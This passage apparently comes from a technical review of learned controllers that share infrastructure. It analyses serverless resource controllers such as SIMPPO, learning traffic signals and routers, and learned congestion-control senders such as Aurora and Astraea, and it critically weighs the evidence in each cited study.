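The driving experiments took place entirely in simulation, and the new neighbors were imitations of human drivers. Cloud researchers have trained controllers separately and then run them together on real machines. The main study is SIMPPO, by Qiu and colleagues, in which every neighbor is a learned controller of the same design.

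### One controller per function

In serverless computing, a customer uploads a short program, called a function, and the cloud provider decides how much processor time and memory it receives. Qiu and colleagues gave each function on OpenWhisk, an open-source serverless platform, its own learned controller. Copies of a function run in containers, which are isolated compartments on a server. The controller can change a container's processor share, its memory limit, or the number of containers.

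Each controller observes only its own function: how far its response time exceeds a target, how busy its processor and memory allocations are, whether requests are arriving faster or slower than before, and what it currently holds. The reward at each step is

r = 0.3 · L + 0.35 · (U₁ + U₂) − penalty.

L is 1 if the function meets its target and otherwise the target divided by the measured response time. U₁ and U₂ are the fractions of the allocated processor time and memory in use. The penalty is 1 if the controller attempts an impossible action or reverses its action from one step earlier. Up to 70% of the reward therefore comes from keeping resources busy, which discourages a controller from holding spare capacity.

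The controller trained on the cluster itself instead of in a software simulator, but no other function was running at the time. The change at deployment is closest to replacement, because other controllers take up capacity that had been idle.

### A processor share that shrinks

OpenWhisk allots processor time by shares, which are relative weights. If a container has 256 shares and all the containers on its server have 1,024 in total, it is guaranteed 25% of the processor's time when the processor is busy.

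In one example from the experiments, a controller in this position adds 256 shares. If no other controller acts, as was always the case in training, it has 512 of 1,280 shares, or 40%. But a second controller adds 512 shares in the same step, which raises the total to 1,792 and leaves the first with 29%. The first controller gains less than 4 percentage points instead of 15.

Containers whose controllers did nothing lose the most. The other containers on the server hold 512 shares throughout, and their portion falls from 50% to 29%. If every controller on a server doubled its container's shares, each container's portion would stay the same. Qiu and colleagues report that the policy in this example made response times up to 14 times as long as in isolation.

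In the second example, a controller adds a container that needs 256 megabytes of memory to a server with 128 free, so the platform has to start the container on another server, which is slow. In the same step, a neighboring controller removes a 128-megabyte container from the first server. That would have made enough room, but the controllers have no way to coordinate.

### Twelve controllers on one cluster

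For the main test, Qiu and colleagues chose 12 functions for tasks such as resizing images, compressing files and finding all prime numbers below 10 million. They trained one controller for each function alone, with request rates drawn partly from records of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Training converged after about 300 episodes of 50 steps. They then stopped all learning and ran the 12 functions together on a cluster with four machines to run functions and one to manage them.

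Qiu and colleagues measured 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. With shared infrastructure, it ranged from 2.2 times its isolated value for file compression to 4.8 times for a graph search. They attribute the increase to simultaneous decisions. Each controller acts on the latest measurements while the others are also acting, so the outcome differs from what it learned to expect. In this test, the neighbors reacted to one another, but the rules they followed stayed fixed.

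The controllers may also have formed a feedback loop like the one between the two pumps that trained alone. Each function's latency target was 15% above its 99th-percentile latency in isolation. If several functions miss their targets at once, their controllers may all add shares, and the increases largely cancel out. This is a conjecture, because the published results include latencies but not the sequence of controller actions.

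In a second experiment, the 12 controllers trained together from the start, each learning independently. The controller for the prime-number function earned 55.9% less reward per episode than it had in isolation, varied more, and did not converge within the same training budget, as can happen when several controllers learn at once. Qiu and colleagues say that the controllers for the other functions also failed to converge, but show only this one's curve. Latency accounts for at most 0.3 of a possible reward of 1, so a fall this large probably also reflects idle resources or penalties, and does not mean that requests took 55.9% longer.

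Testing the controllers in isolation would have given a developer the wrong ranking. Qiu and colleagues compared their learned controllers with ENSURE, a hand-written program that adds or removes resources when latency crosses a threshold. In isolation, the learned controllers matched ENSURE's latency while keeping processors about 24% busier. When the researchers adjusted ENSURE to keep processors equally busy, the learned controllers were at least 1.6 times as fast. On shared infrastructure, however, ENSURE slowed by only about a third.

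### How SIMPPO represents the other controllers

SIMPPO trains all the controllers together and gives each one a summary of the others. A single controller could instead choose every function's allocation, but the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of functions. Ten functions with five possible actions each have almost 10 million combinations.

For each controller, SIMPPO treats all the others as a single "virtual agent". The virtual agent's summary contains the others' total processor and memory limits, the total changes they have just made to those limits and to their numbers of containers, and their average success in meeting latency targets and using resources. It also includes standard deviations, which show how much the others differ. All the controllers receive the same reward, the average of their individual rewards.

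The summary goes into the value network, which estimates future reward and guides training. The paper describes the policy network, which chooses the actions, as unchanged from the isolated design. If so, the finished policy acts on the same information as one trained alone, and its better results come from what it learned during training. This is not entirely clear, however, because the paper's overview diagram shows the summary as part of each controller's state.

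When Qiu and colleagues replaced their selected quantities with the average of everything the other controllers observe, the slowdown relative to isolation became 2.6 to 9.7 times as large. Training controllers together and giving them information about their neighbors is therefore not enough if that information is poorly chosen.

A central coordinator has to collect these figures from every function, which a serverless provider can do because it manages all the functions. Qiu and colleagues say that the method would not work where customers rent machines and manage their own resources, since no customer can observe the others. A driving policy on a public road similarly cannot collect such figures from the other vehicles.

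The summary has the same length however many functions there are, so nobody has to rebuild the networks when a customer adds one. Functions are grouped by whether they mainly use processor time, memory or data transfer, and a new controller starts with a copy of a network trained on functions in the same group. All the controllers then continue training. When Qiu and colleagues added five functions to the original 12, the average reward fell by 16.6% and recovered after about 300 episodes, or 1.2 hours. Without the copied networks, retraining took about twice as long.

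Each fall is partly due to including the new controllers in the average. In a larger test, adding two functions to 110 lowered the average reward by 5.9%. Two new controllers with zero reward would have lowered the average over 112 controllers by only 1.8%, so the existing controllers must have lost some reward too, unless the new controllers' rewards were far below zero. Adding two functions to a group of five lowered the average by 17.9%, which fits the expectation that each neighbor has less effect in a larger group.

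Qiu's doctoral thesis, *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning* (2024), extends this work. Qiu warns that if customers change their functions too often, the overhead of retraining could outweigh the benefit of learning, and suggests that the method would be better suited to private clouds, where applications change more slowly.

### Contention or misprediction

Functions on one cluster compete for processors and memory no matter how well their controllers predict one another. Some of the slowdown under sharing could therefore come from contention, which would affect any controller, and some from mispredictions caused by the false assumption made in training. Comparing isolated runs with shared runs doesn't separate the two causes.

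The two causes also interact. Processor shares matter only when containers compete for a busy processor. On a server with plenty of idle capacity, the controller in the earlier example would have received all the processor time it could use, and its wrong prediction would have done no harm.

The thesis and the SIMPPO paper also report runs of several other controllers on shared infrastructure, which serve as partial experimental controls. Latencies in the table are 99th-percentile values relative to those of learned controllers in isolation.

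| Controllers under sharing | Functions on the cluster | Latency relative to isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | 12 | 2.2 to 4.8 times |
| Learned together, with a shared reward but no summary | 12 | within 5% of the row above |
| Learned together, acting one at a time | 12 | 1.2 to 1.7 times |
| ENSURE (hand-written rules) | 27 | about 1.3 times |
| SIMPPO | 27 | at most 1.09 times |

SIMPPO's result is the most informative because it shows that the cluster had enough capacity. If each function's load was similar in the two tests, the same machines could serve more than twice as many functions with almost no slowdown. In that case, most of the slowdown among the controllers trained alone was avoidable, and contention in the strict sense explains little of it.

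But selfish controllers might cause avoidable slowdown even if each predicted the others perfectly. SIMPPO also changed the reward, so that a controller no longer gains by taking resources that another function needs more. In the thesis, Qiu gave controllers the shared reward without the summary, and their latencies were no better than those of controllers trained alone. The shared reward was therefore not enough by itself. However, these controllers never settled in training, so the test does not show how well-trained controllers with that reward would perform.

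Qiu also had the controllers take turns. A coordinator let only one act at a time, starting with the function furthest from its target. Training converged, and the reward was within 3% of its level in isolation. This is consistent with simultaneous action having prevented the earlier controllers from learning, and resembles how the two pumps settle once they stop adjusting at the same moment. Latency was still 21.8% to 67.7% above the isolated level, but Qiu found that this was mostly because controllers had to wait for the coordinator. Since the same 12 functions were sharing the cluster, contention and waiting together raised latency by at most 67.7%, compared with at least 120% for controllers trained alone.

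Qiu and colleagues also ran ENSURE under sharing, where its latency was 26.9% to 32.5% above the baseline. ENSURE has no information about other functions either, so lacking that information does not by itself cause slowdowns of two to five times. The learned controllers slowed down more, perhaps because their reward had trained them to keep little spare capacity. This is efficient on an empty cluster, where a controller can get more capacity whenever it needs it. ENSURE over-provisions, and the surplus may have limited its slowdown when neighbors appeared. Running the leaner version of ENSURE under sharing would test this explanation, but the paper reports results for that version only in isolation.

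Some of the best evidence for misprediction comes from removing neighbors. When Qiu and colleagues took five of the 27 functions off the cluster, the average reward of the remaining controllers fell by 11.3%. Removing the functions freed resources, so contention cannot explain the drop. A likelier explanation is that the policies had become suited to a crowded cluster. The change in membership could also have lowered the average if the removed functions had higher rewards than the others, but their rewards would have had to average about 1.5 times the group's. It also cannot be the whole cause, because retraining brought the reward back to about its earlier level. The reward includes resource use, however, so the drop may reflect idle capacity instead of slower responses.

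A more direct test would be to run a controller trained alone beside programs that use a constant amount of processor time and memory, equal to the other 11 functions' average use. If latency rose about as much as it did beside live controllers, contention would be the main cause. If it rose much less, the neighbors' changing demands would be responsible. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports this experiment.

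### How far the results have been repeated

*Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Multi-tenant Serverless Platforms*, an earlier workshop paper by Qiu, Mao and colleagues, reports the same test with five functions. Latency under sharing rose to as much as 4.6 times its level in isolation, close to the later maximum of 4.8 with 12 functions on a cluster of the same size. Crowding alone would probably have produced a clearer difference between five functions and 12, although the functions added later may have been lighter.

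The two papers are not independent, and some of their numbers are hard to reconcile. Both report a 55.9% loss of reward for the prime-number function, but the first describes five controllers and episodes of 200 steps, and the second describes 12 controllers and episodes of 50 steps. Both also report the same latencies for a sentiment-analysis function, 1,190.2 milliseconds in isolation and 1,211.5 under joint training, although it is one of 15 functions in the first paper and one of 27 in the second. The second paper's reward chart has a scale that runs to 150, but 50 steps with at most 1 point each can total no more than 50.

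The later paper may have reused some measurements from the first, or described a set-up that had since changed. This matters most for the 55.9% figure, which is best treated as one result for one function rather than two experiments that agree. The contrast between a severalfold slowdown and one below 10% is better supported because it appears across many functions. But the thesis repeats the paper's results for SIMPPO and adds new comparisons on the same platform, so all of this evidence comes from one research group.

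### Traffic signals that learn together

The frozen policies in the main cloud test could not adapt to one another. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2020) simulates neighbors that keep learning. In its four-by-four grid of one-way streets, a signal at each of the 16 intersections learns when to change its lights. Each signal observes only its own intersection, and its reward is the reduction in the time that cars there have spent waiting. Cars that leave one intersection soon arrive at the next, so every signal affects its neighbors' traffic.

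All 16 signals learned at once without obvious trouble. After 10,000 time steps, the cars' total waiting time was around 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 under a conventional fixed schedule. Alegre and colleagues concluded that the other signals' learning "seemed to be a minor obstacle".

They made this observation in their discussion but did not measure the effect separately. To do so, they would have needed to compare a signal whose neighbors were still learning with one whose neighbors had stopped. They also expected the effect to be more visible in more complex networks. Still, the result shows that controllers can find useful policies while learning simultaneously, as independent learners did in the StarCraft experiments.

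The study did measure the effect of a change in traffic. Every 20,000 steps, the simulator switched between equal flows in both directions and a flow three times as heavy from west to east as from north to south. When the signals stopped learning at the first switch, waiting times rose rapidly. The signals' policies were frozen and none had been replaced, so the increase came from the change in traffic demand, which is not one of the three changes to a neighbor.

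The experiment is still relevant because it shows how much a controller's performance depends on what it can observe. Signals that received both the number of stopped cars and the density of traffic on the approaching streets adjusted after the first switch, and their performance did not drop when the same pattern returned. Signals that received only the number of stopped cars had to relearn the pattern. With a coarser count of those cars, total waiting time after one switch was up to three times as high.

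In the first case, the policy could distinguish the two traffic patterns and keep a suitable response to each. In the second, both patterns could look the same, and learning about one overwrote what the signal had learned about the other. Similarly, when a neighbor changes, a controller may not need to relearn anything if it can observe signs of the change and has encountered the new behavior before.

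### Routers that learn together

Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, came closer to isolating the effect of a neighbor's learning. They simulated a network of 11 routers, some of which learn where to send requests for data. A router's reward is higher when replies return quickly and few requests have to be resent.

Router N3 was trained under two conditions. In the first, it was the only learner, and every other router already used the best next step. In the second, router N9, which receives some of N3's traffic, was learning too. N3 earned less reward in the second condition, and its reward fluctuated more. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't give a number for the difference.

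Tayeen and colleagues attribute the loss to non-stationarity, since each router's results depend on the other's changing choices. But N9 also routed requests less well in the second condition, because a learning router tries routes at random, especially at first. It sent some of N3's requests along slow or congested paths, so N3 would have lost reward even if it had predicted N9's choices perfectly. As in the cloud experiments, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a neighbor that is hard to predict from the effect of one that leaves less reward to gain.

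They could have separated the two effects by adding a third condition, in which N9 chose each route with a fixed probability equal to how often it had chosen that route while learning. N9 would have been about as bad a neighbor as the learning version, but its behavior would not have changed over time. Any additional loss from running next to the learning version would come from the changes in its behavior.

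In the paper's main test, four routers learned at the same time. A simple rule, which always uses the route with the shortest delay unless that route fails, delivered 10% to 36% more data than they did, even though the network carried only one steady stream of traffic. Changing neighbors were probably only part of the reason, because the routers had two other problems that a single learning router could have had with neighbors that never changed. The best possible round trip from N3 took about 50 milliseconds, but more than half of the measured delays exceeded 300 milliseconds, so a router often had to choose again before it knew the result of its last choice. Routers near the destination also received few requests to learn from while the others explored.

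## Internet congestion control: learned senders that meet other senders

The computers at the ends of an internet connection choose how fast to send data. A sender usually shares its path with unrelated senders, and it can't observe how many there are or which software they run. The designer of a learned sender therefore has to guess what its neighbors will be.

### How senders share a link

Suppose two computers send data through the same bottleneck, a link that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbps). If their combined sending rate exceeds that, packets wait in a buffer in front of the link, and when the buffer is full, the router discards new arrivals. The senders don't know the link's capacity, but the receiver acknowledges each packet, so a sender can work out the round-trip time, which grows with the queue, and the share of packets lost. Congestion control is the rule a sender uses to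 set its sending rate from these measurements.

The classical rule, used in the internet's Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), is additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD). The sender raises its rate by a fixed amount every round trip until it loses a packet, then cuts the rate in half. Suppose two AIMD senders share a 100 Mbps link, one sending at 90 Mbps and the other at 10. When the buffer overflows, both halve their rates, to 45 and 5. Each then adds 25 before the link is full again, at 70 and 30. The next two overflows come at 60 and 40, then 55 and 45. The gap between the senders shrinks by half each time they halve their rates and stays the same while they add equal amounts. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) showed that AIMD reaches an efficient and fair state from any starting point.

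In the example, both senders notice the same losses and follow the same rule. If one sender cut its rate by 20% instead of 50% after each loss, it would settle at about 71 Mbps just before each loss, and the other at about 29 Mbps. Either sender would still get half of the link if it shared the link with a copy of itself.

Jain's fairness index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe introduced in 1984, summarizes how evenly N senders with throughputs x₁ to x_N share a link:

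J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [N · (x₁² + … + x_N²)].

For a 9:1 split between two senders, J = 10² / (2 · 82) = 0.61. Equal shares give 1. If one sender has everything, the index is 1/N, which is 0.5 for two senders and 0.33 for three. The index falls slowly at first as shares become unequal, so a large gap can still score high. A 60:40 split scores 0.96 and a 2:1 split 0.90.

### Protocols designed for assumed neighbors

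*TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) presents Remy, a program that designs congestion-control rules. The user describes the expected networks and senders and states an objective. Remy then simulates those networks repeatedly and refines a table that maps signals, such as the current round-trip time relative to the shortest so far, to changes in the sending rate. Remy uses a search procedure rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the resulting rules likewise suit the neighbors in the simulator.

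In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014) used Remy to measure how much wrong assumptions hurt a protocol's performance. They designed two protocols for a link of about 10 Mbps with two senders. The "TCP-naive" protocol was designed with the other sender always running the same protocol. The "TCP-aware" one was designed with the other sender running an AIMD protocol similar to ordinary TCP half the time. They then tested each protocol in a different simulator, alongside copies of itself and alongside TCP.

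When each protocol shared the link with a copy of itself, the naive one had 55% less queueing delay than the aware one and about the same throughput. The aware protocol did better when competing with TCP, getting its fair half of the link, with 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the naive one. If that half was exactly 5 Mbps, the naive protocol got about 3.7 Mbps.

The driving studies lacked this kind of two-by-two comparison. Each protocol did better in the setting its design emphasized, so neither was better overall, and the naive one lost throughput because its neighbor was different from the one it was designed for. The aware protocol built longer queues than the naive one when TCP was absent and shorter queues when TCP was present, so it was not just more aggressive.

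The number of neighbors mattered too. On a 15 Mbps link, a protocol designed for at most two senders took up spare capacity quickly, which works well when there is little competition for it. With 100 senders doing the same, queues became very long. When the buffer was finite, the senders lost so many packets that they retransmitted more data than they sent for the first time. This is over-correction, as with the pumps, although here each neighbor followed the expected rule and there were too many of them. A protocol designed for up to 100 senders did well over most of that range but was slow to use spare capacity when few senders were active.

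Wrong assumptions about the network's links did less harm than wrong assumptions about competing senders. On links of 22 to 44 Mbps, a protocol designed for speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps came within 3% of the throughput of one designed only for that range, though its queueing delay was 46% higher. Designing for one bottleneck when there were two reduced throughput by 17%. Sivaraman and colleagues concluded that a designer can simplify the network's layout but should model the number and aggressiveness of competing senders accurately. They describe their simulations as deliberately simplistic, and better design tools might change the results.

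They also designed one sender mostly for high throughput and another mostly for low delay. When they designed the two separately and ran them together, the low-delay sender had much longer delays than it had by itself. Designing them together gave the low-delay sender lower delay and higher throughput, but the high-throughput sender lost throughput, even on links where it met only copies of itself.

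### Aurora, a sender that trained alone

Aurora, which Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) presented in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, is a small neural network that learned by reinforcement learning. At regular intervals it raises or lowers its sending rate by up to 2.5%. It observes how fast the delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest so far, and how many packets it sent for each one acknowledged. Its reward is

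10 · throughput − 1,000 · latency − 2,000 · loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. An extra 50 packets per second is worth 500 points, which would compensate for a rise in loss of 25 percentage points.

Aurora trained as the only sender on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps. In tests at up to 128 Mbps, more than 20 times its highest training speed, it still used nearly all the capacity. But it was also the only sender in these tests, so they don't show how it behaves alongside others.

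Training without other senders could teach a sender two behaviors that cause problems on a shared link. When Aurora slowed down in training, the capacity it gave up stayed free until it sped up again, but on a shared link another sender might use it. The training links also dropped up to 5% of packets at random, so a lost packet was often no reason to slow down. Jay and colleagues present this tolerance of random loss as an advantage over Cubic, Linux's default congestion control, which cuts its rate after any loss. When the two share a full link, however, Cubic would keep cutting its rate while Aurora maintained its own.

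Later tests found this kind of dominance. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora flows (a flow is one sender's stream of data) on an 80 Mbps link and reported that Aurora left competing flows no share. Aurora and BBR, a hand-designed protocol, had 10 to 60 times Cubic's throughput when competing with it. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) left Aurora out of their experiments because their earlier work had shown that it crowds out other flows, whether or not those flows also use Aurora.

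### Exploiting a neighbor's fixed rule

Jay and colleagues warned that training Aurora beside TCP could make the problem worse, because Aurora might learn to cause occasional packet loss so that TCP would back off and free capacity. This was a conjecture, since they did not train Aurora beside TCP. Aurora's dominance over Cubic is not evidence for it, because a sender can crowd out Cubic merely by failing to slow down.

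An invented example shows how Aurora's reward could encourage a learned sender to overload a link. The learned sender and an AIMD neighbor each send 250 packets per second on a link that carries 500. The neighbor halves its rate after a loss, then adds 5 packets per second in each interval. If the learned sender overloads the link for one interval and loses 5% of its packets, its reward falls by 100 points. The neighbor drops to 125 packets per second and needs 25 intervals to recover. If the learned sender uses all the freed capacity during the recovery, it gains about 16,000 points, before discounting and any penalty for extra delay. By repeating the overload every ten intervals, it could hold the neighbor between 50 and 100 packets per second indefinitely.

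A policy exploits its neighbor when it gains by triggering a reaction that harms the neighbor. A learned sender does this when it overloads the link and takes the bandwidth its neighbor gives up by slowing down, as does a commuter who pushes in ahead of a driverless car because it always yields. Exploitation can be a best response to the neighbor in the simulator, but it depends on that neighbor's rule staying the same. If someone retunes the neighbor to slow down less after a loss, the learned sender gains less by overloading the link. If a sender that ignores loss replaces the neighbor, the learned sender loses packets and gains nothing. A neighbor that adapts might start overloading the link too, and then both would lose packets.

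A policy trained on replayed traffic could not learn to exploit the way TCP backs off, because recorded traffic does not react to the policy. A neighbor that reacts by a fixed rule makes the simulation more realistic, but the policy can exploit that rule.

The closest test of the conjecture is the TCP-aware protocol of Sivaraman and colleagues, which Remy designed partly by training it alongside a fixed AIMD neighbor. The protocol took only its fair share, and TCP's queueing delay fell. But Remy maximized an objective summed over all connections, which included the logarithm of each connection's throughput. Halving a neighbor's throughput therefore lowered the objective as much as halving the sender's own, whereas Aurora's reward counts only Aurora's results. The experiment suggests that training beside TCP is safe with a shared objective, but it doesn't show what a sender rewarded only for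 its own results would learn.

One could test this by training two copies of Aurora with its original reward, one beside TCP and the other beside a steady stream that has the same average rate but ignores loss. If only the first copy learned to cause bursts of loss, it would have learned to do so because TCP backs off.

### Repairing a sender that trained alone

In *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) looked for small changes to Aurora's training that would make it share bandwidth more fairly. As motivation, their introduction reports that Liao and colleagues found that Jain's index drops below 0.5 when a second Aurora flow joins an established one, meaning that the first flow has more than twice the bandwidth of the second.

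That figure can't be right for two flows, because their index is at least 0.5 even when one flow takes the whole link. A 2:1 split would give 0.90. Mbrice and Liu cite the figure but did not measure it. Liao and colleagues' account of the test gives no index for Aurora, but it describes one of "multiple flows" taking practically the whole link. With three flows, that would give an index close to 0.33, so the figure may come from a loose reading of a test with more than two flows.

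In their own simulator, Mbrice and Liu measured an average index of 0.901 for two ordinary Aurora flows over 50 runs, with a minimum of 0.672. One flow had a head start of 50 steps out of 400. These values correspond to splits of about 2:1 and 5.6:1, which are unequal but far from a monopoly.

They suggest that their Aurora was less aggressive because its training included random losses of up to 5%, which taught it to retreat quickly. But Jay and colleagues trained the original with the same range of losses, so this doesn't explain the difference. Link speed may explain more. Mbrice and Liu's two flows shared about 3.5 Mbps, which is within Aurora's training range, while Liao and colleagues used an 80 Mbps link. Mbrice and Liu also used a simplified simulator instead of sending real packets. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

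Mbrice and Liu tried three modifications and retrained Aurora with each. The first subtracts a penalty from the reward when the sender exceeds its estimated fair share. The second gives the policy two more observations, an estimate of the number of competing flows and its own share of the estimated capacity. The third multiplies the penalty for loss. They ran each modified sender beside an unmodified Aurora and beside Cubic. The table shows the best setting of each modification, with throughputs in Mbps:

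| Sender under test | Jain's index beside Aurora | Throughput: sender / Aurora | Throughput: sender / Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 0.901 | not reported | 3.03 / 0.32 |
| Fair-share penalty | 0.876 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 3.24 / 0.25 |
| Two extra observations | 0.863 | 2.3 / 1.2 | 3.17 / 0.28 |
| Loss penalty four times as large | 0.873 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 2.35 / 0.45 |

Mbrice and Liu conclude that moderate reward shaping achieves the best fairness, but it was the best only of the three modifications. None of the three did better beside Aurora than an unmodified Aurora did, even though Mbrice and Liu chose the settings using scores from this same test. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.1), and they trained each version only once, so the test doesn't firmly establish that the changes did harm.

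A stronger fair-share penalty made the split clearly less fair. At two and a half times the best setting, the modified sender took 3.1 Mbps and left 0.4 for its neighbor, for an average index of 0.638. Mbrice and Liu suggest that it learned to take bandwidth during its head start and then keep it. The result comes from a single training run, so the sender may also just have learned badly.

The larger loss penalty did help when the modified sender competed with Cubic, reducing the ratio of its throughput to Cubic's from 9.5 to 5.2. But the modified sender lost 0.68 Mbps and Cubic gained only 0.13 Mbps, so total throughput fell by 16%. The report claims that its modifications preserve total throughput, which is true in competition with Aurora but not with Cubic.

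Mbrice and Liu also estimated that Cubic's throughput was on average 24% lower beside unmodified Aurora than when Cubic had the same link to itself, and 12% lower beside the version with the larger loss penalty. A ratio of 9.5 to 1 therefore overstates the damage. Cubic would have left much of the link unused anyway, probably because it slows down after random losses, and Jain's index doesn't distinguish capacity taken from a neighbor from capacity the neighbor could not use.

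### Astraea, a sender that trained beside copies of itself

For their system, Astraea, Liao and colleagues changed the training itself, placing two to five flows on one emulated link in each run. Links ranged from 40 to 160 Mbps, with round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. All the flows followed the same policy and received the same reward, which rose with their total throughput and fell with delay, loss, unequal shares and unsteady rates. The researchers measured inequality by the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs, because Jain's index hardly changes when shares are nearly equal.

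As with joint training in clusters, the value network received information about every flow during training, while the policy network received information only about its own flow. The trained sender therefore needs no information from its neighbors, so it can be used on the open internet.

In the main fairness test, three Astraea flows started 40 seconds apart on a 100 Mbps link. Their average fairness index was 0.991, roughly equivalent to shares of 37%, 33% and 30%. After a flow arrived or left, the rates took an average of 0.4 seconds to come within 10% of the fair share. Orca, a learned sender built on Cubic, took 1.5 seconds, and Vivace, which adjusts its rate by continual trial and error, took 3.4 seconds. Liao and colleagues report that the index stayed high with 10 to 50 flows on a 600 Mbps link and, in a further test, with up to 1,000 flows.

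Most protocols in the 2014 study did much worse when the number of senders went far beyond the design range. Astraea may avoid this because of how its policy responds to delay. All flows at a bottleneck experience the same queueing delay, but a flow with a small share keeps speeding up at a delay that makes a flow with a large share slow down. Bandwidth then moves from large flows to small ones until their shares are equal, however many there are. (One passage of the paper states the relation between share and tolerated delay the other way round, but the mechanism works only if small flows tolerate more delay, as the paper says elsewhere.)

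Astraea's reported fairness may be partly due to the test links. Mazilu and colleagues examined Astraea's published code and found that its emulated links used fair queuing, in which the router itself divides capacity among the flows. Such a router would even out the shares of quite unequal senders. Mazilu and colleagues tested Astraea without fair queuing and called the result very good but not exceptional.

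In their tests, two Astraea flows shared a 100 Mbps link almost equally at round-trip times up to 140 milliseconds, the limit of the training range. Between 160 and 200 milliseconds, the shares became less equal. Fairness also declined at link speeds outside the training range. Liao and colleagues had reported a fairness index above 0.95 in every condition they tried, including 200 milliseconds. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because two flows with a 61:39 split still score 0.95.

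### Beside protocols it never met

Astraea's training included no other protocol, so testing it beside Cubic changes the type of neighbor. Liao and colleagues ran one Astraea flow with a growing number of Cubic flows at a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds. They describe the ratio of Astraea's throughput to Cubic's as generally acceptable.

Mazilu and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions, running one Astraea flow alongside one Cubic flow on a 100 Mbps link. They varied the round-trip time and the buffer size, which they set relative to the bandwidth-delay product, the amount of data that fills the path when no packets are queueing. With a buffer one-fifth of the bandwidth-delay product, the two flows shared the link fairly evenly at most round-trip times. Cubic took a larger share as the buffer grew, and with a buffer four times the bandwidth-delay product, it took nearly the whole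 link whenever the round-trip time was above 60 milliseconds.

Much of that last range lies within Astraea's training conditions. Astraea trained at 100 Mbps, with round-trip times up to 140 milliseconds and buffers of this size, and it shared such links fairly with a copy of itself. Only the neighbor was new, so replacing the neighbor caused the loss.

Astraea loses bandwidth to Cubic in large buffers because of the same sensitivity to delay that makes it fair to its copies. Cubic speeds up until the buffer overflows, whatever the delay. Astraea slows down as the queue grows, and another Astraea flow would do the same. Cubic instead fills the space that Astraea leaves, so the delay stays high and Astraea slows down further. In a small buffer, the queue can't grow long enough to have this effect. The TCP-naive protocol of 2014, whose designers assumed that every neighbor would be a copy,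 also lost bandwidth to TCP.

In networking, a sender is "friendly" to TCP if it takes no more bandwidth than TCP does. Astraea passes this test even when it is nearly starved, so a report that a learned protocol is friendly doesn't mean that it shares fairly. Aurora, which was trained alone, fails the test because it crowds out Cubic, while the jointly trained Astraea gives way to Cubic.

Hand-designed protocols can also be unfair to other protocols. Mazilu and colleagues found that BBRv3 crowded out Cubic when buffers were small and shared more fairly when buffers and round-trip times were large. But the result with large buffers shows that a sender can get a reasonable share of bandwidth when competing with Cubic in conditions where Astraea could not.

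Including the other protocol in the training data doesn't guarantee fairness either. Sage, another learned sender in the comparison, learned from recordings of existing protocols, some of them competing with Cubic, and its reward included fairness toward Cubic. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced its developers' finding that Sage shared a link fairly with Cubic in one configuration. Over a broader set of conditions, however, Cubic got most of the link, even when buffer sizes were within Sage's training range.

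Astraea's training environment can run other protocols beside the learned flows, so its developers could train it alongside Cubic. The 2014 results suggest that this would help, but would lengthen queues when every sender runs Astraea. A reward that counted only the Astraea flows would also favor policies that exploit Cubic.

Even a network that ran only Astraea might eventually contain different versions. Liao and colleagues decided against letting each computer continue to learn, because the policies would drift apart and could share links unfairly. They propose that an administrator retrain the policy centrally and distribute the update. Unless every computer installed the update at once, old and new versions would share links. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Mazilu and colleagues tested such a mixture. Mbrice and Liu provide the closest evidence. Their modified versions of Aurora shared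 links with the original no more fairly than two originals did with each other, and in one case far less fairly.

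## Recorded traces tested against field data

Recordings of real connections already reflect the effects of the neighbors on each path, so the designer of a learned sender may not seem to need to guess which neighbors the sender will meet. But replay is safe only if the recording is an exogenous trace, one that the controller could not have affected. Nobody can tell this from a single recording, because it doesn't show what would have been measured if a different controller had been running at that moment.

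A randomized trial avoids this problem. If a service assigns its users to controllers at random, each group has on average the same networks and neighbors. A quantity that the controllers don't affect should then have the same distribution in every group. If the distributions differ by more than chance would explain, the recording was not exogenous. Matching distributions are weaker evidence that it was, because two controllers that act alike may distort their recordings in the same way.

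### Throughput measurements on Puffer

Video services cut each program into chunks a few seconds long and store every chunk in several versions. An adaptive bitrate algorithm picks which version of the next chunk to send. A larger version looks better but takes longer to arrive, and the video stalls if the player's buffer of downloaded chunks runs out. Puffer, a website run by Stanford researchers, streams live television in ten versions and randomly assigns each visit to one of several bitrate algorithms, without telling the viewer which. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports that Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 people in about a year.

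Simulators of bitrate algorithms usually replay the throughput that past viewers got. If c is the recorded throughput for a chunk, the simulated buffer, measured in seconds of video, follows the rule

new buffer = max(0, old buffer − chunk size / c) + chunk length.

The rule assumes that c would have been the same if the algorithm had chosen a different version of the chunk.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) checked this assumption with more than ten months of Puffer data, covering over 230,000 streams on slow connections. It compared viewers of BBA and BOLA2, two hand-written algorithms that choose a version mainly by how full the buffer is. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar network paths, but their measured throughputs had clearly different distributions.

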